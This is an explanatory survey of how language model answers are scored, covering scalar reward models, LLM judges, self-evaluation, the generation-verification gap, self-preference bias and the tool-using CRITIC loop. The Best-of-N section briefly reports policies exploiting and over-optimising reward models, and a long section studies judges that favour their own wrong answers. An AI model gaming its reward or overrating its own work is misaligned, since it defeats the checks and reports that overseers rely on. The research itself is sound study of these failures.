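# Tool-assisted self-evaluation and separate reward models for judging language model answers

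## Ways to judge a language model's answer

A large language model can write many answers to the same question, some better than others. Developers need a way to score these answers when they train the model or want to show a user only its best attempt. People can do the scoring, but they are slow and expensive, and a training run can go through thousands of batches of answers. Language models therefore do much of the scoring. The scorer can be a separate model trained for the purpose or the same model that wrote the answer. Either can judge from the text alone or first run a web search or some code.

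### Why training needs a score

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, does not teach it to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model that has only been pretrained. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

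Reinforcement learning changes this behaviour by trial and scoring. The model under training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts. A scorer gives each answer a number. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely. In symbols, the change to the weights $\theta$ follows

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

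where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer likelier. $\Psi$ is a number computed from the score, and it sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. Many methods get it by comparing an answer with the average for its prompt. If three answers score 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4, so the optimiser pushes the last answer up with a weight of 3 and the other two down with weights of 2 and 1. The policy never sees what the scorer was supposed to reward, only these numbers, so the scorer's mistakes go into the weights along with everything else.

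A short program can score answers to some prompts by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running a test suite on submitted code. Most requests have neither a known solution nor a test suite, so developers use learned scorers for those.

### How a scalar reward model learns

A reward model is a separate model that developers train to score answers, usually on preference data. Each example in that data contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person or another model preferred. The most common kind is a scalar reward model, which returns one number and no written reasoning. Developers build it by adding a small layer to an ordinary language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$.

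The labels record choices and the model outputs numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{better beats worse}) = \sigma\big(r(x, \text{better}) - r(x, \text{worse})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

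The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the pairwise loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{better}) - r(x, \text{worse})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the better answer 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The sigmoid of the difference, 0.8, is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the labeller prefers the better answer. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the prediction would drop to 31% and the loss would rise to 1.17. If the better answer scored 3 points higher, the loss would be only 0.05. Training therefore corrects the model mostly on pairs it ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin, and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

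Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The loss also does not tie the scores on one prompt to those on another.

For reasoning tasks, an outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward model scores each step leading to that answer.

A preference-trained reward model learns what labellers chose, and labellers disagree. For that reason, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%. A scalar model also relies only on its own weights, with no outside source to check. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows the consequence with the scores that one 8-billion-parameter reward model gave three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which names quantum superposition, got 4.48. The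 same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer version of that wrong answer got 4.66. Applying the sigmoid to the score differences gives the correct answer about a 50% chance of beating the short wrong one, and the longer wrong answer about a 54% chance of beating the correct one.

### Judges, self-evaluation and tools

A judge is a language model that reads one or more answers and returns a score or a choice, usually with written reasoning. The easiest way to get one is to write a prompt. Lambert reprints a well-known template with instructions to compare two answers on points such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard their length and order, explain the comparison briefly, and then print a letter for the winner or for a tie. To produce a score, *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses a verifier that writes out its reasoning and ends with "Yes"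 or "No", and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

Prompting relies on whatever judging skill a model already has, whereas developers train a reasoning judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict. Many papers call such a model a generative or reasoning reward model, so the distinction between judges and reward models is blurry. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two fields as gradually converging.

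In self-evaluation, the policy or a copy of it judges the policy's own answers. This removes the need for a separate judging model. But if a false belief led the policy to a wrong answer, the policy may still have that belief when it checks the answer.

A judge that sees only the text can lack a fact it needs, however well it reasons. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The judge may not know something, such as whether a stated dosage matches current prescribing information. Or the verdict may depend on something the text does not record, such as what a code patch does when it runs. A tool is an outside program whose result the judge can read, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. A judge with tools can work in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result, and then either looking further or giving its verdict. The survey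 classifies the interfaces of 34 tool-using judges and finds that code execution and search are the most common.

Reward models that use tools differ from reward models that score another model's tool calls, such as those that Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained for *ToolRM*.

### Three questions to ask of any experiment

A typical paper in this field reports that one way of scoring answers beats another. The two ways often differ in several respects at once, and three of these are easy to confuse:

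- Is the judge the policy, or another model?
- Does it see outside evidence, or only the answer and the prompt?
- Did anyone train it to judge, or does a prompt do all the work?

Suppose a team replaces a policy's untrained check of its own answers with a separate, trained reward model that can search the web, and accuracy rises by ten points. The gain might come from the search results, the training, or the second model's different knowledge. To isolate the effect of search, the team would have to run the same trained judge with and without the search engine.

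The main systems here differ on the three questions. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) prompts a frozen model to check its own answers with tools, while T1 uses one small model to both write and verify. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) presents Themis, a reward model that calls tools. The evaluation agent is a prompted judge with search and code execution. OpenReward and TIR-Judge are judges trained to use search and code, respectively. In self-rewarding training, a policy learns from the scores it gives its own answers.

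| System | Who judges | Outside evidence | Trained to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC | The policy | Search or code | No, prompts only |
| T1 | The policy, with small added sets of weights | Code or document retrieval | Yes, on a larger model's verifications |
| Themis | A separate reward model | Seven tools, including search, a calculator and code | Yes, on preference pairs with examples of tool use |
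| Evaluation agent | A separate model | Search and code | No, prompts only |
| OpenReward | A separate model | Search | Yes |
| TIR-Judge | A separate model | Code | Yes |
| Self-rewarding training | The policy | None | Varies between versions |

CRITIC and Themis both use tools, but they differ in which model judges the answer and in whether that model was trained to judge, so we could learn little about the effect of either difference from a gap between their results. T1 counts as self-evaluation because the same small model writes and verifies the answers, but that model learned to verify from a larger teacher, so its success is not evidence that a small model can learn to verify without help.

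### Three yardsticks

Pairwise accuracy is how often a judge picks the answer labelled better out of two. The test takes little effort to repeat because every judge can be given the same answers and labels. Guessing gives 50%, but the scoring rules can change this baseline. Tan and colleagues show each pair to a judge twice, with the order swapped, because order can affect the verdict, and they count contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under that rule, a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order cannot change its verdict and guessing still gives 50%.

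Best-of-N means sampling N answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. The test is how good the kept answers are. One mistake can matter more here than in a pairwise test. For example, if a judge ranks 16 right and 16 wrong answers perfectly except that it puts one wrong answer first, it gets 240 of the 256 right-wrong pairs correct, a pairwise accuracy of 94%, but still selects a wrong answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, point out that a larger sample is more likely to contain both a correct answer and one that exploits the reward model. They found many reward models over-optimising in this way on a set of coding problems.

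The remaining way to evaluate a judge is to train a policy on its scores and measure how good the policy becomes. This takes the most resources, but it matters most to anyone building a reward model for training. Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on the preferences of a different reward model, and entered them on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, the best copy had a rating of 1216, against 1178 for the original. Four of the nine were rated a few points below the original, a difference within the margin of error, so training on those four reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect.

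The same experiment tested whether measurements of a reward model made without training a policy predict how well a policy trained with it performs. Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the trained policy's performance among these leading reward models. Nine reward models, one starting policy and one training method (direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of pairs) are weak evidence for a general rule, and Frick and colleagues warn against treating the result as one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that scores on their benchmark closely tracked best-of-N results. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less well. When the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, the trained policy could turn out much worse, even if the reward model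 had a high score.

### What the benchmarks contain

Five sets of fixed answers appear repeatedly in papers and are still in use. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests on RewardBench 2 and PPE.

- RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties (questions with several valid answers). Outside the ties, one right answer stands among four, so guessing gives 25%.
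- RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. Each comes with a better and a worse answer in three styles (short, long, and long with formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-4o, on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions. A further 270 pairs from Claude bring the total to the 620 that You and colleagues list.
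- PPE Correctness, the half of Frick and colleagues' benchmark that has checkable answers, has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. Automatic checkers from five existing benchmarks mark every answer right or wrong, and the subjects are general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following.

How hard a benchmark is depends partly on where its wrong answers come from. Many of the chat pairs in RewardBench set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, so a judge can do well by recognising the stronger model's style. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness take both the right and the wrong answer from the same model, which mostly removes this shortcut. Tan and colleagues chose this design because they assumed that a model that cannot answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. They accept that this may make the test unusually hard for GPT-4o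 itself.

None of the five benchmarks was built to measure the value of tools. A code interpreter can show which of two programs has a bug. But in many of RewardBench's safety pairs, the better answer is the one that refuses a dangerous request, and search results don't help identify it. A benchmark's average score combines both kinds of pair, so a tool that helps a great deal on some questions can appear to help only a little.

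## How well a model judges its own answers without tools

CRITIC includes a no-tool condition that measures how well a model judges answers from the text alone. This provides a baseline for measuring what a search engine or code interpreter adds. A simple way to test self-evaluation is to sample many answers from a model, have the same model check each one, and see whether the answers it accepts are right more often than the full set. If they are, the model can check its answers better than it can produce them, at least on those questions.

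### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this test into a definition. Let $f$ be the model that generates answers, $g$ the model that verifies them, and $J$ the average quality of the answers, which for questions with a known solution is the share that are right. The verifier gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a weight function $w$ turns the score into how much that answer counts. The generation-verification gap is then

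$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ stands for the generator's answers after reweighting. The simplest weight function is a filter, which gives a weight of 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap measures self-evaluation.

If half of the sampled answers to a question are right, a verifier that accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones will accept 40 right and 20 wrong answers out of 100. The accepted answers are then right 67% of the time, a gap of 17 percentage points over the original 50%. A verifier that accepts 80% of both right and wrong answers keeps 40 of each, so accuracy stays at 50% and the gap is zero. If a tool exposes more of the errors, so that the verifier still accepts 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, it keeps 40 right and 10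 wrong, and accuracy rises to 80%.

A shortcut gives the same results. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by a single ratio:

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\text{ after} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\text{ before} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

The ratio is 2 for the first verifier, 1 for the useless one and 4 for the one with the tool. A stricter verifier that accepted 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would also have a ratio of 2 and reach the same 67%, but it would reject more right answers.

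How much a ratio of 2 raises accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. It raises 50% to 67%, but 90% only to 95% and 10% only to 18%. For this reason, Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. The rise from 90% to 95% is almost half of the largest possible gain, while the rise from 10% to 18% is less than a tenth. No verifier can help by filtering if the policy never samples a right answer to a question.

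### How large the gap is

Song and colleagues measured the gap on Qwen, Llama and Yi base models released in 2023 and 2024. Base models have been pretrained but not tuned further. For each question, they sampled 128 answers and had a model check each answer once. In the multiple-choice check, the score is the probability the model gives to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the chain-of-thought checks, the model writes out its reasoning, then gives either a score out of ten or a yes-or-no verdict. They also ran tournaments, in which the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

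On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most gains were small. Qwen-2 72B got 81.7% of its answers right, and filtering by its own yes-or-no verdicts added 2.5 points. Qwen-1.5 7B gained 4.1 points from 53.2%, while Qwen-1.5 0.5B stayed at 11.3%. The relative gap was 20% for the 72B model and 14% for the 7B model. When models used chain-of-thought to score answers out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. Instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the judges people use in practice, did not always follow that trend.

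The form of the check also mattered. Keeping only the top fifth of answers by multiple-choice score lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points, so this model's wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones. Combining several weak checks could help. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three different checks, the gain for Qwen-2 72B rose to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single check.

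A cross-verification study with the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families varied the generator and the verifier one at a time. With the generator fixed, the generation-verification gap grew as the verifier became more capable, measured by pretraining compute. With the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable, because a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to find. Using a small model to check a large one did not always produce a gain. On this evidence, the value of a second model depends mostly on how capable it is compared with the generator.

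Two further tasks show that checking an answer is not reliably easier than producing one. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, Qwen-2 72B got 41.5% of its answers right, and filtering changed this by between −0.05 and 0.3 points, depending on the threshold. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking adds no information. However, they tried only the multiple-choice check on this task, and it was the least stable check on maths.

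The other task was sudoku on a four-by-four grid. Checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers and comparing the grid with the clues, but even this can be too hard for a particular model. The 7B model solved 2.1% of attempts and gained nothing from filtering, while the 72B model solved 8.8% and gained 17 points.

### Checking facts from memory

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives a more complicated picture than the Natural Questions result, which suggests that models cannot check facts from memory. The paper compares how often a model can state a fact with how often it correctly judges a proposed answer. It calls the difference a generation-verification gap, a term also used for the gain from filtering, which is a different quantity.

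Eight open models were trained on text that stated 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, but contained no questions about them. Every model could judge proposed answers before it could supply the answer itself. When training moved to unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to state the old ones, but their ability to judge answers about them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

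GPT 5.4, one of OpenAI's flagship models at the time, showed the same pattern on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked for a score, it was right 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, so it was about 6.7 times as likely to accept a true score as a false one. If it were equally good at rejecting its own wrong answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

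That condition matters because the false scores in this test came from the experimenters, whereas a model may still rate its own wrong answers as correct when it checks them. Song and colleagues tested models on their own samples and found almost no gain on factual questions. The two results do not contradict each other, though the source of the errors may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different models and questions.

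Davidson and colleagues also found that models they retrained on a changed version of a fact gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one. A judge that relies on memory rather than a search engine may therefore approve an outdated answer. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to how well the flagship models stated or checked facts overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. This is what one would expect if the model lacks the fact.

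### Training a model to check itself

None of the models so far had been trained specifically to check answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training helps, and whether training to solve problems helps as much. They used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes. One version was rewarded for right answers and the other for correct verdicts on its own answers. Each training batch for the second version contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. All the models then judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

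| Size | Verdicts correct before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to verify solutions. This conclusion fits their two smaller models well. But for the 7B model, training to solve produced most of the improvement that training to verify did, and they tested no larger models. Applying the conclusion to today's much larger models would require more evidence.

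More surprisingly, training only to verify also made the models better at solving. Across six maths benchmarks, the 7B model trained this way averaged 38.4%, almost the same as the 38.9% of the version trained to solve, and it used about a quarter as many tokens. Learning to verify also helped slightly in choosing among answers. Adding the 1.5B model's verdicts to a majority vote over its own samples raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 55.2% to 56.4%. For the version trained to solve, adding verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%.

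This method needs no tool when the model is in use, but training requires known solutions. A program compared every sampled answer with the known solution to decide which verdicts to reward, so the method cannot be used directly to train a model on requests that have no known solution.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, work on requests of that kind and need far less data, but they train a different skill. Their model writes an answer and then predicts the scores that an outside judge, GPT-5.4, will give it. There are five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their measure of success is

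$$\text{calibration} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. Qwen3-4B-Base, with no training for the task and only a few examples in its prompt, reached 0.632 on the HelpSteer2 dataset. That corresponds to missing by roughly 1.8 points on each score.

Training alternates between two phases. First, reinforcement learning rewards the model for both good answers and accurate score predictions. Then the model trains on the scores the judge gave, with the loss applied only to the score digits, not the answer text. After 15 rounds on 160 different examples, calibration reached 0.731, an error of about 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.675 with around 5,000 examples. The three models ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring instead.

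Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that pretraining had already produced the ability and training only brought it out. The untrained model's score supports this less strongly than it appears to, because judges' scores on such requests cluster in the middle of the scale, and a model that always predicted a middling score would also beat random guessing. A more important problem for using self-evaluation as a filter is that the model predicts the judge's opinion, which can be wrong. If GPT-5.4 gives a false answer 8 out of 9 for correctness, a perfect predictor will also give it 8. All the evaluators in the study were language models, and nobody compared the predictions with human ratings.

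### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A filter fails when the verifier accepts too many wrong answers, and self-preference is one suspected cause. Song and colleagues saw a possible sign of it when their models scored their own answers out of ten and every model gave ten most often. But a good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. To measure the bias, researchers have to separate it from this legitimate preference.

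Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions with known answers. The questions came from MATH500, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Each judge saw every pair in both orders and gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging answers to it, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90.

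Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. In MATH500 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

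The 97% is a share of the cases where the judge chose its own answer, and the 86% is a share of the cases where its own answer was wrong, so both can be true. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 pairs with one right answer each, and its own answer is right in 960. If it chooses its own answer in 950 of those and in 34 of the other 40, it is right in about 97% of the cases where it chooses itself, but it misses 85% of its own errors. Someone who ranks models on a leaderboard may care mostly about the first number. The second matters more for self-evaluation, which is meant to catch those errors.

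Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined judgments of three other models as the reference. It defined a judge's bias as the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the reference gives them. Small models were by far the most biased. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, compared with only 2.1 points for the 14B version.

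In one study, harmful self-preference grows with capability, while in the other, bias shrinks with model size. One problem is that both measures also reflect inability to judge answers. A model that guesses because it cannot tell good answers from bad ones will choose its own bad answer half the time, even if it does not favour its own text.

### How much of the bias survives a control

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier experiments, including the two just described, and added the missing control. Whenever the judge's own answer was the worse of the pair, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the same rival, and asked the judge again. They defined self-preference as the extra probability that the judge gave to its own bad answer compared with the substitutes.

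Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older methods measured exceeded the control. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. A selection shows how much the cases differ:

| Judge | Task | Own bad answers tested | Average vote for own bad answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
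| Qwen2.5-14B | AlpacaEval | 900 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 873 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The top row largely explains the result for small models in *Beyond the Surface*. The 0.5B model gave about half its vote to worse answers whether or not it had written them, so it was choosing almost at random. The larger Qwen models voted for their own worse answers less often, but more of that vote was specific to their own text. This excess vote for a judge's own text was statistically significant for seven of eleven judges on MMLU and two of eleven on MATH500. The largest excess on MATH500 is based on only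 20 wrong answers, so its exact size is unreliable.

A model can be a poor filter for its own answers despite the 10.4% figure. The control subtracts every cause that would also make the judge accept another model's bad answer, including false beliefs. A judge that has learned the wrong capital of a country, for example, will accept that capital from any model. Accepting a wrong answer does the same damage whatever the cause, and Qwen2.5-72B still gave 62% of its vote to its own wrong MMLU answers.

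The figure does matter for choosing a remedy. Roytburg and colleagues' result suggests that judges go wrong mostly because the questions are hard for them. If so, a different judge of the same ability would accept nearly as many wrong answers. Switching to any other model would solve most of the problem if judges mainly favoured text they recognised as their own.

### Reducing self-preference

Longer reasoning may reduce harmful self-preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues found that it was highest when judges gave a verdict immediately, lower when they first reasoned step by step, and lowest in models trained to produce long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The drop was larger in maths and code than on MMLU. The long-reasoning judges were also trained differently from the others, so longer reasoning may not fully explain the drop.

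When Roytburg and colleagues tested the step-by-step prompt against their control, it reduced self-preference for some judges and increased it for several Qwen models. These findings can be reconciled if reasoning helps a judge find errors in anyone's answer, which would lower the older measure, but doesn't change the extra credit the judge gives its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues used ordinary instruction-tuned models, so it is still unknown whether long, trained reasoning reduces that extra credit. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues saw no clear advantage for reasoning models on open-ended requests. A 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning overrated itself by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model of that size.

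Changing the answers worked better. When another model rewrote both answers in the same catchy style before the comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This suggests that part of the preference depends on an answer's style, which a judge may favour whether or not it recognises the author.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models with a different design. Two strong models with no other role in the study, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every model's answers to 100 requests. The team kept only pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10, and treated these as equal in quality. They then counted how often a judge chose its own answer over an equal one, whichever answer came first. From this they subtracted how often the judge chose a designated answer, again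 in both orders, when the equal pair came from two other models.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. A bias close to zero does not mean that a model judges well. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of −0.001 because it almost never chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped, whoever wrote them.

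The baseline counts each pair of outside answers with either one as the designated answer, so it mostly reflects how consistently the judge decides. It does not correct for a preference for a style that the judge's own answers happen to share. A judge that favors long answers and writes long answers would therefore appear to prefer its own. Which answers count as "equal quality" also depends on the two scoring models, although their classification of pairs agreed with that of three human experts on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

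To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. The bias fell by 31.5% on average. The baseline scored each answer on its own, so the improvement may partly come from comparing the two answers side by side.

### What this implies for a separate reward model

A separate reward model scores text that it did not write, so it cannot favour its own answers. If Roytburg and colleagues are right about the size of this bias, removing it solves only a small part of the problem. To do much better than self-evaluation, the reward model would need another advantage, such as greater capability, training in judgement, or evidence that the policy did not have.

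A reward model may also share the policy's errors. Developers can build both from the same pretrained model, so that they start with the same facts and omissions. If the policy gives a wrong date because its pretraining data contained that date, a reward model with the same pretraining may well give the answer a high score. In the earlier example, the reward model could accept 40% of wrong answers in general but 80% of the ones this policy tends to write, and on those the gap would be zero.

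None of these studies compared a reward model built from the policy's own base with one built from another, so whether the first shares more of the policy's errors has to be inferred. In the closest evidence, Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on past closing prices of the S&P 500 share index. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same items more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If errors overlap that much between models from different companies, they probably overlap more between models built from the same base.

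Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch in lineage between the reward model and the policy can harm the trained policy, so choosing a reward model from another family to avoid shared errors carries its own risk. A search result or a program's output can also help catch a shared error, because it does not depend on what either model learned in pretraining. The judge still has to search for the right thing and read the result correctly.

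## A model that checks its own answers with tools: CRITIC and T1

CRITIC is an early test of whether a search engine or code interpreter can expose errors that a language model misses when it rereads its own answer. Gou and colleagues used the same frozen model to write, check and rewrite each answer, guided only by a few worked examples of tool use in the prompt. Any improvement must therefore come from the outside evidence or from the extra rounds of thinking and rewriting, and a no-tool condition helps separate the two.

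Gou and colleagues mainly tested text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, but also tested three sizes of Llama 2. Both OpenAI models date from before April 2023 and are far weaker than today's flagships.

### How the CRITIC loop works

For a factual question, the loop has five steps:

1. The model reasons step by step and gives an answer.
2. A prompt asks what is wrong with that answer. The model considers whether the answer is plausible, meaning that it fits the question, and whether it is true.
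3. To check the facts, the model writes a search query. A program sends the query to Google, opens the first result and returns up to 400 characters of it. The model can use the search tool up to seven times.
4. The model's comments and the search results together form the critique. The model reads the question, its old answer and the critique, then writes a new answer.
5. The new answer goes through the same check. The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row.

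*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of the worked examples. The question is whether John H. Auer and Jerome Robbins are both directors, and the proposed answer is "Jerome Robbins". The critique first notes that the question needs a yes or a no. The model then searches for each man, the results show that both directed, and the revised answer is yes.

For a maths problem, the model writes a short Python program that computes the answer. The critique includes the program's result or its error message. The loop runs for up to four rounds and stops early if the result stays the same for two revisions in a row. The model therefore in effect accepts a program by rewriting it without changing its result.

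### What the tools added

In the no-tool condition for factual questions, the model wrote its own evidence from memory in place of the search results. In maths, Gou and colleagues removed the interpreter's output from the critique. The table shows ChatGPT's results. The first three rows give F1 scores on 500 questions per dataset. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, and 100 is a perfect match. The other rows give the percentage of problems solved.

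| Dataset | First answer | Loop without tool | Loop with tool | Loop with tool, on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
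| TabMWP (word problems with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

Search produced most of the gain on factual questions. Averaged over the three datasets, the loop added 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. For text-davinci-003, it added 5.6 points with search and none without it.

In maths, feedback from the interpreter added little. On GSM8K the loop gained 5.7 points with it and 4.5 without, a difference of about 16 problems out of 1,319. In both conditions an interpreter ran the final program to get the answer, which made the arithmetic reliable, so the experiment only tested whether seeing the output helped the model find its mistakes. Mostly it did not, because a program with a reasoning error can still run normally. Of ChatGPT's 363 wrong programs, 281 contained a reasoning error, such as a misread question or a forgotten condition, and only 21 had a syntax or runtime error.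 The loop repaired 57% of the programs whose output was unreasonable, such as a negative number where none made sense, but only 27% of those with a reasoning error.

The gain from search also reflects more than better judgement, because the model rereads the search results when it rewrites the answer, and a snippet may contain the right one. ReAct, one of the baselines, lets the model search while it is answering, with no separate check afterwards. On HotpotQA, ReAct reached 50.2, close to CRITIC's 52.9, so most of the improvement there could come from having a search engine. On TriviaQA, ReAct scored 69.8, well below the 79.2 that ChatGPT reached from memory. Answering first and searching afterwards worked much better on that dataset.

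Gou and colleagues also measured the verdicts directly, by having ChatGPT judge whether its own answers were right. On HotpotQA, its verdicts were correct 54.0% of the time when it only chose between "true" and "false", and 76.5% when it searched and wrote a critique first. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.0% on AmbigNQ and from 83.8% to 88.2% on TriviaQA. But 86.4% of ChatGPT's TriviaQA answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate as one that searched and wrote a critique.

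I would want one more condition before crediting search with all of this, because the simpler check had no written critique either.

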